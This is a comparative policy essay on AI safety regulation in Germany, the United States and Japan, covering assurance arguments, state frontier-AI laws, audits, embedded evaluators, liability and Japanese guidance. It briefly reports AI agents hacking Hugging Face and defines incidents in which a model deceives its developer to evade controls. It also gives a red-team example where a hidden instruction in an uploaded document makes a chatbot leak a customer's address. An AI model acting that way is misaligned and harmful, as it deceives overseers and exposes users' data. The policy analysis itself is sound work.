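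Adler and Kläs described a two-part safety argument proposed by ExamAI, a German research project. The first part would show that the maker had chosen the best combination of safety measures and reduced the risk as far as practicable, taking costs and benefits into account. The second would use numbers to show that the remaining risk was low enough. The first part closely resembles ALARP, and the second is similar to the numerical limits that British regulators added to it.

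They wanted governments to promote research on assurance cases and bring the researchers into standards committees. They argued that laws should concentrate on the main safety claims, because a detailed requirement may play no part in a valid argument that a particular machine is safe. But they expected standards to explain how to build the argument, which could give inspectors something to check.

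In 2026, Locherer and colleagues, from two German universities and the sensor maker ifm electronic, pointed out that neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation mentions assurance arguments. They proposed using one to show a notified body that an AI safety component conforms to the law. The manufacturer would build the argument during development, with claims precise enough to measure and models simple enough for an assessor to understand.

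Locherer and colleagues give an example of why an ordinary test may fail for an AI system. To check whether a sensor can detect people, an inspector may use a standard object such as a black cylinder. A conventional sensor that detects the cylinder will probably detect a leg. But an AI system could learn to recognise the cylinder and still miss people. Locherer and colleagues suggest that the testing authority might use data the maker has never seen, provided that the data represent real conditions.

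The safety argument would also continue after the sale. A system that detects people near a machine might miss the same person in five successive images. If the maker had set that as the limit, it would have to treat the claim as false, look for the cause and update the system. The American standard UL 4600 calls for similar measurements in self-driving cars.

This would fit the AI Act fairly well, because the Act already requires most of the necessary documents and an assurance argument would explain how they support one another. But the proposal has not yet been tried on a real approval, and its authors admit that turning a safety requirement into a measurable property of an AI model is very hard. Small companies may also be unable to afford the tools and staff. Locherer and colleagues go too far when they suggest that a system with such an argument should no longer count as high-risk,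 since the Nimrod aircraft had a safety case and was still unsafe. The Omnibus has made their combined route through the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation out of date, but a notified body could still use the argument under the Machinery Regulation alone.

### The German AI Safety and Security Institute

On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new institute is partly modelled on the British AI Security Institute. The German institute will test frontier models and advise the government, but it has no regulatory powers.

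The German institute began as a small unit drawn from the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), and the government announced on 31 August that it would be based in Berlin. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, though ministers plan to widen the institute's work later and have not settled its permanent legal form. Pralle and colleagues favour a state-owned company, which could pay more than the civil service and move money between projects quickly. The British institute has £66 million a year and a more competitive pay scale than other departments. Most proposals for the German institute's budget range from €60 million to €75 million.

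Withholding regulatory powers from the institute is meant to help it gain access to unreleased models. Developers do not have to show it these models, and they are more likely to do so if its staff cannot use what they find against them. Pralle and colleagues therefore see a problem with the present arrangement, because BNetzA could use confidential test results to ask the Commission to act against a developer. They suggest the institute might pass on only findings that do not concern a particular company.

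That would protect the institute's access, but if its testers found a dangerous fault in one model, the institute would withhold the results that regulators most needed. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information itself, but regulators would have to know what to ask for. A rule that let the institute report serious dangers and keep other results confidential would avoid the worst outcome, although some developers might then refuse to cooperate.

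In the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, Germany and Britain also agreed in 2026 to share good practice in testing AI, align their research priorities and exchange expertise. The statement commits neither country to a common test or level of acceptable risk. Germany could hardly have agreed to terms that bound developers, because the AI Act puts the Commission in charge of supervising general-purpose models. The German minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the cooperation respects the AI Office's powers.

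## American AI safety frameworks, disclosure and audits

In the EU, frontier AI developers have to explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk of a new model is acceptable, but no American authority is entitled to that explanation before a release. California, New York and Illinois instead require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, the policies on dangerous capabilities that the main developers were already publishing voluntarily. A developer that departs from its framework breaks the law, but it decides what to promise in the framework. The federal government has issued voluntary guidance, and six companies have made non-binding promises to the White House.

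### Three state laws

California acted first, with SB 53 in September 2025. The laws of New York and Illinois closely follow its definitions and structure, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties apply to large developers, meaning those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

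The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

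California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

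New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles much the same subjects. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can add reporting requirements. Large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in New York, but it mainly identifies the company's owners and contacts and contains no safety argument.

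Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the only one of the three laws that requires an outside audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure statement from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
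| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

For a company just above the revenue threshold, a fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. New York originally set maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

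### Gaps in incident reporting

In all three states, an event usually counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has led to harm. An event also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially raises the risk of catastrophe by doing so. OpenAI's agents seem to have injured nobody when they hacked into Hugging Face, so a developer could argue that it doesn't have to report a similar attack.

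The deadlines also depend on the developer noticing the incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that after OpenAI's failure, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. They are more worried by another event that summer, when researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents with models below the computing threshold.

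The laws also do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. Britain's boiler law of 1882 at least let the Board of Trade investigate an explosion after the owner reported it.

### Federal guidance and the White House accord

The main federal document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. It is voluntary, although state lawmakers use it as a baseline, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The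 government renamed the center in 2025 and made it industry's main contact for voluntary testing.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary safety accord, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that monitors them, an independent auditor and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that it leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

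The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must form its monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, but faces no penalty for missing that deadline. The companies should also publish a roadmap of technical controls for areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by then, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also mentions January dates for board reviews.

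The companies have to hire auditors a month before they agree on the minimum controls. Until they agree, an auditor can describe what a company does but has no common standard to test it against.

### Following a framework and being safe

Suppose two developers test whether their models help novices carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. One developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards if novices succeed twice as often with the model as without it. The other promises them only if novices succeed five times as often. Both models triple the success rate, and neither developer adds safeguards. Although the models are equally dangerous, only the first developer has broken the law, and an Illinois auditor would report a deviation only at that company.

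This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. The laws limit that temptation somewhat by requiring a developer to explain how it incorporates standards and best practices, publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Critics can therefore compare frameworks and embarrass a company that weakens its own. But officials do not have to decide whether a framework is good enough. SB 53's opening findings state that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but none of its operative sections makes this a duty.

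New York almost imposed such a duty. As the legislature first passed it, the RAISE Act barred developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised this clause because it would provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public. Four months later, the final version left it out. A developer whose model causes a disaster now needs to show that it kept its promises, where the clause would have required it to argue that the risk had been reasonable.

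The case for the narrower law is that AI changes too fast for regulators to write good rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for this reason. That is a good argument against prescriptive rules, but the clause New York dropped set a goal rather than prescribing how to meet it. A duty to avoid unreasonable risk doesn't go out of date when models improve, but it is harder to enforce because a court would have little settled practice for deciding what is unreasonable.

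OpenAI has endorsed the states' approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, a process it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If other states copy the approach, they will probably copy this omission.

### What California still has to settle

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which guided the drafting of SB 53, called its approach "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues examined how California should carry out that approach. They defend SB 53 as a response to an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, but those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law lets AI companies design their own precautions for now and collects evidence for later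 policies.

The usefulness of that evidence will depend on choices the law leaves open. Singer and colleagues name three: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. These definitions use computing power and revenue, which are fairly easy to check but don't measure danger. A well-funded new company might train a very capable model before it has $500 million in revenue, and would then be exempt from most of the duties.

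If a company writes only that it "works with experts to assess biological risk", its safety framework is so vague that almost any conduct complies. Outsiders can check more when the company names the tests, the result that triggers action and the person who can stop a release. But too much detail might help attackers or tie a company to tests that no longer work, so officials cannot simply demand as much as possible.

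Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report from a developer and may review reports from the public. Its staff need technical knowledge, and probably the developer's records, to tell a harmless software fault from the first sign of a model escaping control, but the law gives them no express power to demand those records or inspect a model.

California's rules so far rely much more on trust than on verification. Singer and colleagues accept that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Few experts are available to do this, as the later careers of people involved in the report show. One contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

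### Auditors as accountants

Illinois will verify compliance through a yearly audit. The developer hires an auditor that has experience using experts in frontier model safety, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted version. State officials also get the redacted version.

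The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, compares these auditors to the large accounting firms that check companies' finances. Accounting firms risk their reputation whenever they approve a company's accounts, and the coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving those of the energy company Enron. But that risk had not made Andersen careful enough. In 2000 Enron paid it about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Congress concluded that reputation was insufficient, and in 2002 it created a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. SB 315 creates no such board and does not expressly forbid an auditor to sell the developer other services.

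Financial auditors have accounting rules that define revenue and debt, but no comparable rules exist for frontier AI. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but does not define the internal controls that the auditor must assess (DLA Piper, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says AI auditors face complex judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement even on the main risks, and says it remains hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know.

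An audit without good criteria may be worse than none if it reassures people. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of hiring software. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Auditors compare how often the software selects people of different sexes and races, but the law does not define a failing result. It also leaves employers considerable room to decide that it does not apply to them. A 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18.

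Supporters of audits answer that criteria can develop along with the profession. California passed two laws in 2026 to develop both. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. Boiler inspection developed similarly, with the Manchester association examining boilers decades before ASME published its code. But engineers then had many explosions to learn from, and boilers changed far more slowly than AI models do.

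The other common objection is that the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor could still fear losing next year's contract. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes Daniel Didech, a sponsor of the bill, as saying that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the work. His remark addresses capacity more than independence, since a specialist firm that loses one of the few large frontier developers as a client may lose much of its income. A state could instead appoint the auditors and charge the developers for them. New York and Illinois already divide their administrative costs among developers.

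### Evaluators inside the companies

The accord's list of controls, auditors and board oversight also comes from corporate finance. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force as director of national intelligence, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies' financial reports. Anthropic has borrowed from banking. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six employees of the outside evaluator METR had received access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff, and compared them to resident bank examiners, whom regulators station inside the largest American banks.

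OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreed on a range of work with each of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Illinois auditor | Resident bank examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Company's permission | Agreement with the company | State law, but the company chooses the auditor | Federal law |
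| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope | Whatever is reasonably necessary to check compliance | The bank's records, under legal powers |
| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Company publishes the report with redactions | Findings normally stay confidential |

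METR's broad access at Anthropic is most useful for finding problems nobody expected. An evaluator limited to biological risks may never see a conversation among engineers about a faulty monitor, but someone with an employee's access might. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so the comparison with bank examiners applies only to METR. At OpenAI, how the company uses its right to request delays matters because a critical report that comes out a month after a model's release cannot affect the decision to release it.

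The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power. An examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR works at Anthropic because the company invited it. But METR can tell the public what it finds, which a bank examiner normally cannot. Legal power alone is not sufficient. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

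Working inside both companies could help METR notice when one has weaker precautions than the other, but it also makes METR depend on their goodwill for much of what it knows. Neither company's arrangement replaces an audit under the Illinois law, which checks whether the developer followed its framework. The voluntary arrangements do go further than the compulsory audits in letting evaluators investigate whether the model itself is dangerous.

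### What liability adds

Lawsuits could provide the missing judgement on whether a developer took enough care, but so far they have done little about catastrophic risk. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, is weaker. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it.

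In New York and Illinois, the agencies that administer the laws can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. Under all three state laws, only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits for violations. All three laws leave other legal duties in place, so an injured person can still sue for negligence or a defective product. The new documents may make such cases easier to win, because a claimant could use a framework to show what precautions the developer thought necessary and an audit report to show that it did not take them. Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in litigation, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. As in other American industries, the fear of lawsuits may discourage developers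 from keeping the candid records that an auditor needs.

The best-known cases concern harm to individual users. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including some for product liability, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product was defective. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that the company cut safety testing short to release the model sooner. OpenAI denies responsibility. If a jury hears such a claim, it may have to judge how carefully the company tested its model, which no American regulator had to do before the release.

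Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which courts still dispute, and let people sue a developer for defective design or failure to warn. Such lawsuits would work much better for injuries to individuals than for the disasters the state laws address. After a biological attack, claimants would have to prove that the attacker could not easily have carried it out without the model. Even if they succeeded, the damages might exceed the developer's assets.

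## Japanese guidance and voluntary evaluation of AI

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no penalties, whereas American states can fine a large AI developer that departs from its published framework. The Japanese government therefore has to influence developers through guidelines, inquiries and advice. Japanese institutes and engineers have also written detailed guidance on testing AI, but companies are free to ignore it. In November 2026, after some companies had refused to cooperate with official inquiries, the government outlined a bill that would add penalties.

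### A law without penalties

Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (official English text, Japanese Law Translation, 2025) has 28 articles, most of which give tasks to public bodies. Only Article 7 is aimed at business in general. Under it, companies that develop, sell or use AI should try to use it to become more efficient, and they must cooperate with government measures.

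Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms. Under Article 16, the government analyses cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights, and then gives companies guidance and advice. One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a survey of Japanese AI law, points out that Article 16 requires the government to act on its findings. The survey also mentions press reports that officials may name the companies concerned. But when parliament passed the Act, its committees asked officials not to demand burdensome disclosures from companies.

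The government adopted its guideline under Article 13 on 19 December 2025. Under the guideline, companies should involve senior managers in monitoring AI, explain within reason where their training data came from, guard against criminal misuse, plan for breakdowns and talk to the owners of the data. It sets no absolute standard, because each company is supposed to decide what suits its product and its role in society.

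The AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in 2024, give more practical advice, including checklists for developers, providers and business users. The March 2026 version added the risks of AI agents and of AI in physical machines. For intellectual property, the government proposed a "comply or explain" code, under which a company either follows a principle or explains why it does not. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reports that the public was sceptical of the adopted code because it is not binding.

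The cabinet approved the first basic plan under the Act in December 2025, aiming to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It replaced that plan with a second on 14 July 2026 and intends to revise the plan every year for now. In the second plan, the government promises to use Article 16 more quickly and to review the Act continuously.

### Agile governance

The second plan calls this continuous review "responsible agile governance". The idea comes from reports the trade ministry published between 2020 and 2022. The reports argued that technology now changes too fast for officials to write detailed rules, so the government should set goals and leave companies to choose how to meet them and explain their choices.

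A company following this approach works in two cycles. In the inner cycle, it designs its controls, runs the system, evaluates the results and improves the controls. In the outer cycle, it asks whether the risks or society's expectations have changed enough to require new goals. If a maker of hiring software finds that its program overlooks older applicants, it corrects the program in the inner cycle. If employers start using the program to decide whom to dismiss, the maker has to return to the outer cycle, because its original goals did not cover that use.

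This is goal-setting regulation without the burden of proof that British law places on employers. A company does not break the AI Promotion Act by explaining its AI controls badly. But agile governance can also be mandatory. In June 2026, seven members of the government's regulatory reform council recommended replacing detailed specifications with performance requirements. Their opinion paper, *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (2026), also calls for new or stricter rules where the risk justifies them.

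### The safety institute's guides

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which the government set up in February 2024, published two guides for testing AI that year. The evaluation guide is for systems built on large language models and has ten headings: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. Under each heading, the guide describes the desired state and suggests checks. For robustness, for example, a developer might test whether the system still answers consistently when users make spelling mistakes.

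The guide has no pass mark. A developer that finds inconsistent answers in 2 per cent of its tests must decide for itself whether that is acceptable, and a hospital and a games company could reasonably decide differently. The guide helps developers avoid overlooking a whole category of risk, but outsiders can learn little about how safe a system is from a company's statement that it "followed the guide".

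The second guide divides red teaming into 15 steps, from forming the team to following up on repairs. For example, if a company connects a chatbot to its customer records, the red team first identifies what needs protection, such as home addresses. It then writes a risk scenario, in which one customer obtains another's address, and an attack scenario, in which a hidden instruction in an uploaded document makes the chatbot look up the address. After trying the attack, the team reports its findings, and the people responsible for the chatbot plan the repairs.

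### AIST's quality levels

Engineers at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute, went further in specifying how much work is enough. Their Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, first published in 2020, separates the qualities that users notice from those that developers can control directly. The first edition covered three qualities that users notice and set levels for each.

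| Quality | Levels | What decides the level |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0 to 4, with finer steps near the bottom | How serious the harm could be and whether a person could prevent it |
| Performance | 0 to 2 | 2 if the product must reach an agreed measure, 1 if the developer only has to aim for it, 0 if nobody has yet chosen a measure |
| Fairness | 0 to 2 | 2 if law or accepted social rules demand equal treatment, 1 if fairness is desirable, 0 if there is no such requirement |

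Suppose, for example, that a customer's contract requires hiring software to find at least 90 per cent of qualified applicants. Performance is then at level 2. Fairness is also at level 2, because Japanese law forbids sex discrimination in recruitment. A wrong ranking injures nobody, so the developer sets safety at level 0.

These levels determine how thoroughly the developer must work on the internal qualities, such as the coverage of the data and the stability of the trained model. The guideline has three grades of work, and this software needs the second. At that grade, the developer must have data on each important risk factor paired with each value of every other attribute. If the risk factor is being a woman, and the other attributes are age, with four groups, and occupation, with six, there are ten pairs to cover, such as women over 50 and women engineers. Covering every combination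 of sex, age and occupation would take 48 groups. Checking pairs is much less work, but it could miss a fault that affects only women engineers over 50.

AIST's safety levels follow the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, but the IEC levels correspond to maximum failure rates, while AIST's mostly determine how carefully a team must work. The 90 per cent figure in the example came from the customer, and the software would still be at level 2 if the contract had said 60 per cent.

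### Testing against expectations

QA4AI, a consortium of Japanese companies and academics, has published guidelines on testing AI products since 2019. The guidelines cover the data, the model, the whole system, the development process and, unusually, the customer's expectations. If a customer expects a voice assistant never to misunderstand anyone, the developer must either improve the product or persuade the customer to expect less.

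The consortium also recommends testing techniques for when nobody knows the right answer. One is metamorphic testing, in which the engineer changes an input in a way that should not affect the output, then checks that the output stays the same. For example, no one can say exactly what score an applicant deserves, but changing only the applicant's name should not change the score.

Making expectations explicit can keep a developer from promising too much. But the customer for hiring software is the employer, and the applicants whom the software may treat unfairly have no part in the negotiation.

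### D-Case

Japan also has its own form of assurance case, called D-Case. It grew out of DEOS, a government-funded research project on dependable computer systems that began in 2006. D-Case uses the British notation GSN and adds a way to connect the argument to a running system. For example, a claim about hiring software might rest partly on a monitor that compares how often the software recommends men and women. If the difference goes outside the agreed range, the evidence no longer supports the claim, and the people responsible have to repair the software or revise the argument.

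In 2018 Fuyuki Ishikawa and Yutaka Matsuno, one of D-Case's developers, applied this approach to machine learning. They argued that engineers cannot know in advance how well a trained model will perform, so they should expect to keep revising the argument as evidence arrives. British researchers later made a similar point about frontier AI.

A British safety case usually has to persuade a regulator, while the DEOS researchers wanted everyone with a stake in the system to reach agreement and record it. If the system fails, the record shows what they had accepted and who was responsible. This approach suits a country where officials and companies usually settle requirements together.

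Agreement is a poor substitute for sceptical review. Japan's nuclear utilities and the safety commission, for example, agreed not to prepare for a long power failure. A D-Case would have recorded that agreement clearly but would not have made it any sounder. The AI Promotion Act does not require companies to write a D-Case.

### The Hiroshima reporting scheme

Japan brought its preference for voluntary commitments to the G7, which it chaired in 2023. That May it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, developers have been able to report how they apply the code in a questionnaire, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, publishes their answers. The answers cover subjects such as how a company finds risks, secures its models and handles incidents.

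Nineteen organisations took part in the first round in April 2025. By March 2026 there were 25, nine of them Japanese companies, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The answers let readers compare companies that would otherwise describe their work in different ways. But no one grades the answers, and developers can choose not to take part.

### What happened when companies refused

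In January 2026 the Japanese government investigated Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, because people were using it to make sexualised images. The minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said on 16 January that the government had asked X for immediate improvements and had received no answer, according to The Vibes' *Japan launches probe into X's AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026). Japan then threatened "all possible measures", as Kwaak (2026) reports in *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action*, although the AI Promotion Act contained no measures that X had to obey.

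X may not have been the only difficult company. In October a Cabinet Office working group began to review the law. In its outline of 18 November, the group stated that some unnamed companies had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). Members had also noticed a gap in the article, according to the same news site's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). Article 16 covers cases where someone's rights have already been infringed, so it is unclear whether officials can use it to demand a report when harm is only likely.

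The working group consulted six companies on 11 November. Anthropic called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that the costs would fall on domestic companies if the rules did not reach foreign ones.

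On 27 November the government presented an outline of the bill. It would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, and would allow officials to issue recommendations and orders, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) and prison terms of up to a year. The government has not yet submitted the bill to parliament.

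The working group wanted these penalties to be "indirect", meaning that a developer with weak safeguards could be punished only for ignoring what officials then demanded, not for the weakness itself. The group also wanted to cover foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent, but it had not decided how capable a model must be before the duties apply. It also proposed a larger role for J-AISI. Officials who order a developer to improve its safeguards will need some view of what is good enough, which the institute's guides do not yet contain.

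### Habit or strategy

The Act looks much like earlier administrative guidance. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* uses the term "administrative guidance" for the advice that officials give under Article 16, and adds that the government may publish information about a company. Officials consulted industry before changing the rules, as they do for factory machines. The proposed penalties keep the old sequence, in which officials ask first and compel a company only if it refuses.

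There is also good evidence that Japan left out binding rules on AI deliberately, for economic reasons. The ruling party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (自由民主党, 2024) is subtitled "towards the world's most AI-friendly country". That December, a government panel warned that excessive regulation could obstruct innovation and wanted law only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). The Cabinet Office explains the Act by saying that Japan lags in developing and using AI and that many people are anxious about its risks. Japanese ministries impose binding rules on boilers, food-processing machines and driverless cars, so habit alone would not have led Japan to leave them out for AI.

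The two explanations are compatible. Politicians who wanted to attract investment could choose a light law more comfortably because guidance had often worked before. But a foreign AI developer doesn't need a Japanese permit to release a model, so it risks much less by ignoring a ministry's advice than the companies that used to follow such advice would have.

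## How far tradition explains the differences

Japan's light AI law could be explained by either habit or economic strategy, and the role of tradition is similarly unclear in other countries. Germany's binding AI rules, for example, rely on conformity with standards, a familiar German method, but they came from the EU. Comparing how several countries deal with the same hazard is the best way to separate tradition from other causes. Social scientists have done this for workplace accidents but have hardly begun to do it for AI.

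### Safety at work in four countries

British law lets an employer weigh risk against cost, whereas Germany, France and the Netherlands set more ambitious goals for safety at work. A possible explanation is the theory of Varieties of Capitalism, which suggests that coordinated market economies protect workers better than liberal ones. Companies in liberal economies such as Britain rely mainly on competition and contracts, while those in coordinated economies such as Germany also negotiate through associations and with trade unions.

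Rothstein, Demeritt and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Varieties of Risk Regulation in Europe*. They compared the four countries as part of HowSAFE, a larger project on how European states deal with failure, which also covered fields such as flooding and food safety. According to the project's documentation, each national team studied laws and official policies, then interviewed regulators and interest groups to learn what was not in the documents. The British team alone held 56 interviews across all the fields and countries.

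Rothstein and colleagues found no systematic difference in how strictly the four countries protect workers. All four trade safety against cost, but they differ in how openly they do so and how they justify it. Death rates are consistent with this. HSE puts the 2018 rate at 0.61 deaths per 100,000 workers in the UK and 0.55 in Germany, though such rates depend on much besides the law.

In an earlier conference paper, Rothstein (2015) explained how a country can make this trade-off without admitting it. Germany and France portray explicitly valuing life as alien to their cultures, but they put a price on life through social insurance. German employers, for example, must belong to accident insurance bodies, which compensate injured workers and write safety rules. When such a body decides how much of its members' money to spend on prevention, it weighs safety against cost, much as a British employer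 does under ALARP.

Rothstein also argued that an ambitious safety goal has different legal effects in different countries. A British court may enforce an absolute duty exactly as Parliament wrote it, so Parliament often adds an explicit limit. In German law, the constitutional principle of proportionality can limit a duty that looks absolute. If Rothstein is right, the European Commission's case against Britain concerned a difference in wording that revealed little about how well either country protected its workers.

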